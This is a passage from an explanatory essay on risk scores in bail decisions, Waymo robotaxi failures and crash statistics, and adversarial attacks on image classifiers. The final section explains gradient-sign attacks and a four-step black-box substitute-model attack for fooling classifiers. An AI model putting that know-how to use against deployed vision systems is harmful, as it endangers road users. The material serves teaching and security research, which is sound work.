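Commissioners who had the PSA made decisions that matched it slightly more often than those who didn't, but the two groups set cash bail at almost the same rate. The tool seems to have had more effect on which defendants had to pay bail than on how many did.

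Nobody knows how a person who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, so again we can't directly check whether the right people got cash bail. Random assignment gets around this problem by making the two groups of defendants alike, so about the same share of each would come to court on a signature bond. If fewer people in one group received a signature bond and came to court, more people in that group must have faced cash bail needlessly. Using this reasoning, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA did not significantly change the rate of either kind of error, whether the outcome was a missed hearing, a new crime or a new violent crime.

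Following the tool in every case would have led to more needless cash bail. For missed hearings, the commissioners' own decisions were clearly better if needless bail counts as at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed hearing. Below that ratio, the data were inconclusive. The tool was never clearly better. Llama 3, a language model now long out of date, was also harsher than the commissioners.

An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2022) presented to the Royal Statistical Society, also found little overall effect. But it found hints that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and stricter for high-risk men.

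*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, January 2024) gives the final results and reports that the tool had clear but modest effects on bail. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, for example, 45% got a signature bond when the commissioner had the PSA, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. But 28% of defendants in the PSA group and 27% in the other group went on to commit a new crime, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed hearings, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

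Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, both of which they call guesses. One is that the PSA ranked people poorly in Dane County, where missed hearings rose only modestly with the score. The other is that cash bail hardly affects behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on a small cash bail, and that the rest would act the same under either. If so, even a perfect forecast would have achieved little, because the judge's choice between the two barely changed what defendants did.

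A third possible reason is that the same officials heard cases with and without the PSA. They may have applied what they learned from it to the hearings without it, which would make the PSA's effect look smaller than it was.

Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that county staff would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from January 2020, four years before the final results.

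Other evidence suggests that the recommendation affects judges' decisions as well as the score. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive explicit recommendations, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks this is because judges may fear less blame for a release that goes wrong if they followed a recommendation than if they went against one.

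Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the literature as a whole that risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. One review they cite, of 22 observational studies, found small reductions in jailing and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

### Why the studies disagree

In New York and the mid-Atlantic city, algorithms beat most judges. In Dane County, the PSA did no better than the commissioners and produced more false alarms. Part of the difference comes from how the studies compared algorithms with judges. Kleinberg and Angelova gave the algorithm the same number of releases as the judges, so only the ranking of defendants could differ. The Dane County comparison used the county's existing matrix, which recommended cash bail for about 36% of defendants, while the commissioners imposed it on 25%. Some of the extra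 false alarms must come from that severity, since a more lenient matrix would have produced fewer with the same scores.

The tools also differed. Kleinberg's model could combine the details of a criminal record in far more ways than the PSA's points allow, and its gains were about 25% larger than those of a logistic regression on the same data. One defence of prediction in bail is therefore that courts have mostly tested crude tools, and that the fault lies in how people build them, set their thresholds and oversee them. New York's experience fits this defence. The judges whom Kleinberg's model outperformed there already had recommendations from a six-question checklist, but it predicted so poorly that they gave it little weight.

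This defence is plausible, but it relies heavily on simulations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find only one advanced machine learning model in real use for this kind of risk assessment, at Pennsylvania's parole board, so no field trial of a model like Kleinberg's exists to compare with the disappointing one in Dane County. A better model could also rank defendants more accurately and still change nothing, if bail affects behaviour as little as Griffin and colleagues suspect. Courts would also lose scores that are easy to check. Ellis's lawyer can recalculate his PSA score in a minute, but could not do the same with hundreds of decision trees.

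### Discrimination by judges and by models

Judges in New York were less likely to release Black defendants than white defendants who posed the same risk, according to *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) used the chance assignment of judges to estimate how many defendants of each race would miss court or commit a new offence if released. After they adjusted for differences in this risk, about two-thirds of the gap in release rates remained.

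Leaving race out of a model does not prevent this kind of discrimination. Suppose that police stop Black residents more often, so that among defendants who would reliably come to court, Black defendants have longer arrest records than white defendants. A model that counts prior arrests will then give those Black defendants higher risk scores, even without data on race. In New York City's data, a sophisticated machine learning model discriminated against Black defendants in this sense, even though its training data included neither race nor ethnicity.

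Kleinberg and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about their own model, partly because they measured something different, the make-up of the jail population. With the same number of people in jail, that population was 88.9% Black, Hispanic or from other minorities under the judges and 90.1% under the model. When they required the model to jail no more Black and Hispanic defendants than the judges had, it lost almost none of its advantage. This shows that a court could reduce missed hearings without making the jail population less equal, but not that the model treats two people with the same prospects alike, which is what Arnold and colleagues measured in judges.

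Discrimination is easier to correct in a model than in judges. Someone can measure it, change the model and apply the new version to every case the next day, while changing the habits of dozens of judges takes longer. But a fair score does not guarantee fair decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of sentencing in Virginia in which judges who departed from a tool's advice tended to give Black defendants longer sentences.

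### Jailing one person on the record of others

Some people would object to even a perfectly accurate and unbiased score. Ellis has a failure-to-appear score of 5, and half of the people in New Mexico with that score came to all their hearings. If a judge jails him because of it, he loses his freedom over something he hasn't done because others with similar records did it. He can dispute the entries in his file, but he can't prove that he would be in the half who come to all their hearings.

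The usual reply is that judges predict too. A judge who jails Ellis because he has an out-of-state address is also relying on a generalisation about a group, and perhaps nobody has checked it. Some evidence suggests that people predict less accurately than formulas. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) compared algorithms with human participants at predicting who would reoffend. The two performed about equally on one dataset, and the algorithms did better on the other three. The gap was especially large when nobody told the participants after each case whether they had been right, and judges seldom get such prompt feedback.

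The reply succeeds against anyone who wants to drop the score but let judges keep jailing people on their own forecasts. It doesn't show that jailing people on a forecast is right. Someone who takes the objection seriously should want strict limits on detention, whether the prediction comes from a judge or a score, but need not object to using the score to decide who gets a text reminder.

New Mexico compromises between these views by letting district courts use scores to set supervision but not to decide on detention. This rule makes most sense when the judge has evidence about the particular person, such as a one-way plane ticket. Without such evidence, the rule replaces the score, a generalisation that researchers have tested, with the judge's untested generalisation from the charge and the criminal record.

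## How driverless cars fail without an attacker, and what their mileage shows

At a bail hearing, a judge considers the risk score before making a decision, whereas in a driverless car more software processes the classifier's output, occasionally with an answer from a person in a remote office. A classifier's mistake may therefore never affect how the car moves, but the car can also do something dangerous when its classifiers have worked perfectly. Much of the public evidence on both kinds of case comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo has put far more driverless cars on US roads than its competitors, and it publishes its mileage.

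### From the sensors to the wheels

Suppose a driverless car is on an undivided street when an oncoming school bus stops to pick up children. The bus flashes its red lights and swings out a stop arm, a small stop sign on a hinge. Every US state legally requires drivers to stop for these signals, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

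The car's cameras record colour, so they are the only sensors that can detect flashing red lights. Lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses, measures shape and distance and works in the dark. Radar measures how fast things are moving towards or away from the car. The car also has a detailed map of the street, including lanes, traffic lights and permanent signs.

Software then finds and labels the objects in this data, using most of the car's classifiers. One might label the large yellow object as a school bus, another its lights as flashing, and a third its stop arm as extended. Each label depends on a threshold, which has to be low enough that the car doesn't drive past children and high enough that it doesn't stop for every parked bus.

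The car's other sensors and its map can catch some of the camera classifier's mistakes, but they work well for detecting obstacles and rather badly for interpreting temporary signals. If the classifier mistook the bus for a picture on a billboard, the lidar would still detect a solid object about 12 metres long, and the car could avoid hitting it. But lidar can't tell whether a light is red. The map could make up for a missed stop sign at a junction, because the sign is permanent, but no map records where a school bus has just put out its stop arm.

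The next step, tracking, links the objects in each image to those in earlier ones. A flashing light is dark in about half of all images, so the software needs several images to recognise flashing. Tracking also smooths out random mistakes. If a classifier missed the stop arm in one image out of ten, and each miss was independent, it would miss the arm in five images in a row only once in 100,000 times. In practice the misses aren't independent, because the low sun that hides the arm in one image is still there a tenth of a second later.

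A car also needs to remember things it can no longer see. On May 8, 2026, a Waymo car stopped at a junction when one of the officers directing traffic by hand signalled it to halt. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward into a collision. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports these details, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* gives the same outline. The software had recognised the hand signal correctly but stopped acting on it once the officer was out of sight.

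Prediction estimates what nearby road users will do next, such as whether a bus will pull out or a child will run across the road. Planning then chooses a path and a speed, balancing aims that can conflict, such as obeying traffic law and not blocking other vehicles. When the software can't settle a question, it can send the question to a remote assistant, who replies with information or advice but does not drive the car.

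### Waymo and the school buses

On August 20, 2025, Waymo released software with a new way of predicting what other road users intend to do. Its cars already had a feature that stopped them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and moved it while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo gives this account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety. The fault lay in how the software predicted what vehicles were about to do and in the priority that planning gave to keeping out of their way, so a better bus classifier would not have helped.

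Waymo dates the first known case to September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then kept going. News outlets reported an event in Atlanta on the same date, possibly the same one. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the Atlanta car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. The agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

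Waymo's engineers found the fault that month, and the company updated all affected cars between November 5 and 17. On November 20 the school district in Austin, Texas, which had documented 19 illegal passes, asked Waymo to stop driving at the hours when children get on and off buses until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Four days later an NHTSA official emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district told CBS News that Waymo refused, and that by December 1, after the update, the company had received its 20th citation of the school year. When CBS News asked about the federal investigation, Waymo pointed to its overall safety record, including a fivefold reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers.

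Waymo filed the recall on December 10 for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. The company linked 12 citations to the fault and said that it had caused no collisions. Austin alone had counted 20 citations by then, which suggests that the faulty predictions were not the only cause of the citations.

The incident in Austin on January 12, 2026, certainly had another cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on the other side of the road. Three other vehicles drove past the bus. The Waymo car then sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle went by, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car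 drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind it followed, bringing the number that passed the bus to six.

The car acted correctly until a remote agent gave it a wrong answer. Remote agents add safety only if they are more reliable than the software on the questions that are hard for it. The NTSB has not yet said why this agent made the mistake. School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, reports that a Senate investigation has also raised concerns about how driverless car companies use remote agents.

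Five other vehicles broke the same law that morning, so Waymo's cars may be no worse than human drivers at stopping for buses. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall. But a fair comparison would need the number of violations per stopped bus for both Waymo and human drivers, which can't be calculated from a count of citations.

The incidents continued after January 12. Another Waymo car passed an Austin bus on a special-needs route two days later, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports a further case on March 25. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep its cars on the road once it has proof that they are breaking traffic rules. He points out that Waymo could also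 have put safety drivers in the cars.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after the date on which Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools are closed for two or three of those months, and a citation depends on someone catching the violation. Even if the update removed the original fault, other causes may remain, such as wrong answers from remote agents. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA wants to identify what caused the later incidents.

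### Floods and closed lanes

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Its software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down before driving in. The flood carried it into Salado Creek, where crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). Another empty Waymo car had needed rescuing from high water in the city on April 4.

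The resulting recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it had found "an area of improvement". In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says that, as an interim fix, it kept cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This precaution is sensible, but its effectiveness depends on how well Waymo can predict where flooding will occur.

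In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo lists 13 cases from April and May 2026 in which its cars drove into freeway roadworks. In Phoenix, six cars failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them. Nobody had tampered with the signs, so these were ordinary recognition failures. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes on a single day. Waymo says those cars failed to recognise the roadworks, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

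Waymo updated its cars by June 29. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it. Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide and issued a new recall for 4,488 vehicles. The Straits Times reports that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and that Waymo was still working on a remedy.

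Seven cars with the same software can easily make the same strange mistake on the same day if they encounter the same cones, which seven human drivers would be unlikely to do.

### How many miles are enough

A long record without accidents is reassuring because it limits how high the accident rate could plausibly be. Suppose accidents of some kind happen independently, at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The chance of having none in *n* miles is then e^(−*rn*). Setting this chance to 5% gives *rn* = ln 20, or about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. After a million miles without an accident, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as three per million miles.

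Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this to deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US road death rate was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars are at least as safe requires 3/*n* to be no more than that rate, so *n* must be at least about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

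The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% either way takes about 96 deaths, because the relative uncertainty in a count shrinks only as the square root of the count grows. At the human death rate, 96 deaths would take 8.8 billion miles of driving.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's safety data page. That is close to 275 million, but it doesn't settle how the cars' death rate compares with the national one. The national rate includes rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets in five urban areas. Waymo also doesn't yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271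 millions de miles* (2026).

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so estimating their rate takes fewer miles of driving. In three of the five areas, Waymo reports no crashes that seriously injured or killed anyone. The upper bounds in this table come from the 3/*n* formula, and the human rates come from Waymo.

| Area | Driverless miles | Upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Crashes expected from human drivers |
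|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 | 10.1 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 | 3.6 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 | 1.9 |

Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in all three cities. In Los Angeles, the absence of serious crashes is strong evidence that the cars do better than people. In Atlanta it is weak evidence, because human drivers would have had no serious crashes over that distance about 15% of the time. The evidence from Austin is borderline.

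### Waymo and human drivers

Combining the five areas gives a much firmer result. The counts below are calculated from the differences Waymo publishes. The last column gives the range that chance alone would allow at 95% confidence, if the human rate were known exactly.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
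| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Cyclist injured | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |

These totals include crashes that were someone else's fault. Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes were rear-end collisions, which fell by only 48%, while injury crashes between vehicles at junctions fell by 96%.

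Waymo's researchers calculate crash rates for human drivers from police crash reports and official traffic estimates for the same counties. They leave out freeways and count only passenger vehicles. They give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, because crash rates vary greatly by location. By this measure, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

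Waymo's researchers make two adjustments that favour the company, but both are reasonable. First, they raise the human injury-crash rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, since Waymo has to report all of its own. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Second, they count the drivers involved rather than the crashes, so a collision between two human drivers counts twice. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so counting each crash only once would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

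The researchers published the method in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, when the record covered 56.7 million miles. The current figures come from applying it to nearly five times that distance.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started from the crash reports that driverless car companies had to send to the government between July 2021 and December 2024. Many describe trivial events, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. The researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%.

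Of those, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, over about 50 million miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Human drivers covered 222 billion miles in the same places and years. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than theirs, with a margin of error from about 59% to 75%. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

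Clubic adds that the IIHS study found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. The study also found that the crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than for human drivers. The Austin figure is based on little driving, since in 2024 alone the other three cities supplied more than 39 million of the 50 million miles.

### Objections to the comparison

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' objection that the human side of the comparison is too easy to beat. It includes old cars and distracted drivers, while Waymo's cars are new and full of expensive sensors, so these critics think the figures mainly show how well automatic emergency braking works. Waymo answers that it wants to know how its cars change safety on existing roads, where there are old cars and distracted drivers. It has also worked with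 the insurer Swiss Re on a comparison with people who drive the newest cars.

Waymo's answer is fair for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but less helpful to a careful driver with a new car who wonders whether a robotaxi would be safer. Emergency braking mostly stops a car from hitting the vehicle in front, yet Waymo's largest reductions include crashes at junctions, so braking probably explains only some of the advantage.

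The comparison also has gaps. It doesn't adjust for the time of day, although human drivers crash more often late at night. It leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars kept entering roadworks, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Anyone can check the crash reports against a public federal database, but the mileage comes from Waymo. No national rule requires companies to report their mileage, so Teoh and colleagues also used Waymo's figures and could not calculate crash rates for its competitors.

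David Harkey, the president of IIHS, doubts that the current data collection system is good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless fleets. His researchers had to read every crash description by hand and use a great deal of judgement, and they call the method unsustainable as fleets grow. Raw totals can't replace it because they count very minor collisions along with serious ones. Infobae reports that Waymo cars were in 797 crashes in six months. Waymo estimates that, excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph in 41% of its reported collisions.

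These objections seem too small to reverse the result for injuries, because the human rate would have to be more than five times too high to erase the difference. On surface streets in these cities, Waymo's cars almost certainly have a lower rate of injury crashes than the people who drive there now.

### Why a good average can hide a repeated failure

In January 2026, a Waymo car going 17 mph near a school in Santa Monica braked but hit a child, who reported minor injuries, according to the NTSB. The crash figures include collisions like this one, but not a car that drives past a stopped school bus and hits nobody. The flood and the closed lanes also barely affect the figures, because no one was hurt.

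Even if such a failure occasionally injured people, the average would hardly change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car meets a stopped school bus once every 10,000 miles, illegally passes one in every hundred, and injures a child in one of every thousand illegal passes. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. Over that distance, they would meet 5,000 stopped buses and illegally pass 50 of them. If they drove that far every quarter, they would injure one child every five years. At their current rate, Waymo's cars have about 34 injury crashes of all kinds each quarter, so nobody could find the school-bus problem by watching the total.

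Waymo responded to concerns about school buses by citing its overall safety record, which did not address them. The record is a good reason not to ban the cars. If Austin had removed them altogether, many of their passengers would have travelled with human drivers, who injure more people. But the school district only wanted the cars off the road for a few hours on school days, until Waymo could guarantee that they would stop for buses. A low average crash rate is a poor argument against that request, because the pause would have affected few miles, and the cars had a known fault on those miles.

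Infobae also reports a stronger criticism from Phil Koopman, who argues that summary safety figures can work as public relations that play down unusual cases. That is a little harsh, since outsiders can download and check the data. Both the average and the list of specific failures are worth publishing, and a regulator needs the list to know what to fix.

### What an update does to the evidence

Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, but the school-bus fault could not have shown up in that record because it first appeared with the software Waymo released in August. The feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles had not caused this problem in earlier software, but it became dangerous when a different part of the software changed.

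The 3/*n* formula assumes a constant crash rate, and a new software release can change it. The August software was in wide use for about seven weeks before Waymo began to replace it, or about 14 million miles at two million miles a week. Even if no one had been seriously hurt in that time, the upper bound would be 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, the same as Waymo's figure for human drivers. That release's own mileage could therefore barely have shown that it was as safe as a human driver.

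Miles driven on earlier releases are some evidence about the current one, because most of the software and hardware stays the same and Waymo tests its updates before sending them out. But treating all 271 million miles as one driver's record would overstate that evidence. How much the older miles should count depends on how much has changed since, which outsiders usually can't see.

New places raise the same difficulty. Clubic reports that Waymo operates in 15 US cities, while its comparison with human drivers covers five urban areas. Heavy snow would be a distribution shift, and mileage from Phoenix would be weak evidence of how well the cars would cope with it.

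Past mileage is even weaker evidence of safety against deliberate attacks, such as stickers that make a classifier misread a sign. In the formula, *n* has to count the occasions on which the failure could have occurred, which for an attack means attempts rather than miles. If nobody has yet tried a particular trick on a Waymo car, *n* is zero and the formula gives no upper bound, however far the fleet has driven. The assumption of independence would also fail, because an attacker who found a trick that worked could repeat it. The trick might well work on every car with the same software until the company noticed and updated it.

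## How a small change to the input can flip a classifier

Attacks on image classifiers can be much harder to see than graffiti on a stop sign. Changing every pixel value in a digital photograph by a single brightness step, which nobody would notice, can be enough to turn a classifier's confident right answer into a confident wrong one. The short calculation behind this also helps explain why court risk scores fail differently.

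### What counts as an adversarial example

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so the list holds 150,528 numbers, which programmers often scale to run from 0 to 1. Call the list *x* and the classifier's answer *f*(*x*). In the definition used by Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, the altered picture *x* + *δ* is an adversarial example if

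‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* and *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *f*(*x*).

*δ* is the list of changes, ‖*δ*‖ is their overall size, and *ε* is the largest size allowed. This is an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the answer changes at all. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular answer *t*, such as "speed limit", and the second condition becomes *f*(*x* + *δ*) = *t*.

The right answer also has to stay the same. If somebody paints a yield sign over a stop sign, a classifier that answers "yield" is correct. The formula doesn't check this, so researchers choose an *ε* too small to change what the picture shows. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that, for accurate image classifiers and tiny changes, it makes little difference whether an attack has to change the answer or make it wrong. This distinction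 makes a large difference for court records.

There are several ways to measure size. The table applies the three most common to two very different changes to the same picture.

| Measure | What it counts | Every number moves by 1/255 | One pixel goes from black to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | Largest change to any one number | 0.004 | 1 |
| L2 | Square root of the sum of squared changes | 1.52 | 1.73 |
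| L0 | How many numbers change | 150,528 | 3 |

The two changes are about equally large by the L2 measure, though one is invisible and the other is a white dot. A classifier may withstand every change that is small by one measure and still fail on a change that is small by another. *Adversarial Examples* describes attacks that succeed by altering a single pixel, and a printed sticker that makes a classifier label a banana as a toaster. The sticker isn't small by the L∞ measure, because it replaces part of the picture.

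A threat model also has to state what the attacker knows and how they can access the classifier. A white-box attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its internal numbers and training data. A grey-box attacker might know what type of model it is and what inputs it uses. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the answers. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) noted that earlier attacks on neural networks assumed the attacker could feed numbers straight into the classifier. But an attacker who uses a sticker can change only what is in front of the camera.

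### Why tiny changes add up

The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

Logistic regression, the method behind the PSA's points, turns this score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). If an attacker changes each *x*ᵢ by *δ*ᵢ, the score changes by the sum of all the *w*ᵢ*δ*ᵢ. Suppose no input may move by more than *ε*. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker moves every input with a positive weight down by *ε* and every input with a negative weight up by *ε*. Each input then lowers the score by *ε*|*w*ᵢ|, and the total drop is

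*ε* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|) = *ε* × *m* × *n*,

where *m* is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign.

Suppose a classifier's input is a picture made up of 150,528 numbers, and the average weight on each number is 0.01. Changing every number by one brightness step, or 1/255, can lower the classifier's score by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. A score of 2.94 corresponds to a 95% probability that the picture shows a stop sign. The attack would lower that score to −2.96 and the probability to about 5%.

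Random noise of the same size barely changes the score. If a coin toss decided whether each number went up or down, most of the effects would cancel out. With every weight at 0.01 or −0.01, the score would typically move by 0.015, and the probability would stay within about a tenth of a percentage point of 95%. Testing a classifier on grainy pictures therefore shows little about how it would perform against an attacker.

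This derivation comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which also reports a test of the attack on a logistic regression model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Each image has only 784 pixel values, and the attack changed every value by a quarter of its full range. The change is easy to see, but people can still read the digits.

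The example depends on the weights staying the same size as pictures grow. If a picture had four times as many pixels and the weights were a quarter as large, the total effect would be no bigger.

### From weights to gradients

A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. But for very small changes to a given picture, the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is, changes almost in a straight line. The gradient lists the slopes of that line: how fast the loss rises as each input number increases. It can therefore replace the weights in the linear attack. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method, and it sets

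*δ*ᵢ = *ε* × sign(slope of the loss for input *i*).

An attacker can get all 150,528 slopes from a single run of backpropagation, the calculation that developers use to train the network. The method made one network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A system that requests help only when its classifier's confidence is low would miss most of those errors.

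Kurakin and colleagues tried the method on Inception v3, a Google network, with 50,000 photographs from ImageNet. The smallest change they tested, 2 brightness levels out of 255, halved the share of pictures that the network labelled correctly. Larger changes made in a single step, up to 32 levels, did little more damage, because the slopes calculated at the original picture become less accurate further from it. Taking many small steps and recalculating the slopes after each one worked better, and most strong attacks now do this.

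An ordinary network can fail completely against such attacks. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, report that a standard ResNet-50, a common image network, is right on 76.5% of ordinary ImageNet pictures but has a robust accuracy of 0%. Nobody can try every permitted change, so researchers estimate robust accuracy by running a set of strong attacks and counting the pictures the network still classifies correctly. A stronger attack might fool the network on more of them, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the true one.

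Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that targeted attacks, which make a classifier give a particular wrong answer, needed only modestly larger changes to the image than untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong answer. The gap narrowed as image resolution rose.

### Attacking a model without seeing inside it

A carmaker is unlikely to publish the internal numbers of its sign classifier, but an attacker may not need them. An adversarial example made for one model often works on another, which researchers call transfer. *Adversarial Examples* describes a black-box attack that relies on it:

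1. Collect a few pictures of the right kind and record the target's answers.
2. Train a substitute model to imitate those answers.
3. Generate new pictures where the substitute needs more information, ask the target about them, and train again.
4. Use the substitute's gradients to make adversarial examples, and submit them to the target.

Commercial image services misclassified up to 84% of the examples made this way. The method works even on decision trees, which have no gradients of their own.

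Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that attacks transfer between models because models trained for the same task end up with similar weights. When a deep network and a simple linear one both misclassified an adversarial digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. Stevinson and colleagues later tested a related idea on small artificial networks by varying how strongly the inputs in the training data were correlated. Independent inputs led each network to arrange its internal representation differently, so only 5% of attacks transferred, compared with 98% when strongly correlated inputs made the arrangements nearly identical.

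Attacks often fail to transfer from one model to another. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested attacks on eight models for reading ballots and found a transfer rate of 0.6% for one pair. But a low rate for one pair, or even a low average, is weak reassurance because an attacker can choose the substitute that works best. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports that tests using one substitute, or averaging over several, can substantially understate how vulnerable a target is. The best substitutes may be models trained to resist attacks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 models and found that adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples, made it a better source of attacks on others.

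### A court score with four inputs

The PSA's failure-to-appear score is also close to a linear classifier, because it adds up points, but it has four inputs instead of 150,528. Even if every answer could move by 1/255 of its range, the total would change by at most 7/255, or about 0.03 of a point. In reality, the smallest possible change is one whole answer, such as "no pending charge" becoming "pending charge", and anyone comparing the two records can see it.

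In the points table from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, changing one answer from no recent missed court dates to two or more adds four points. For a defendant with no other points, that raises the score from 1 to 4.

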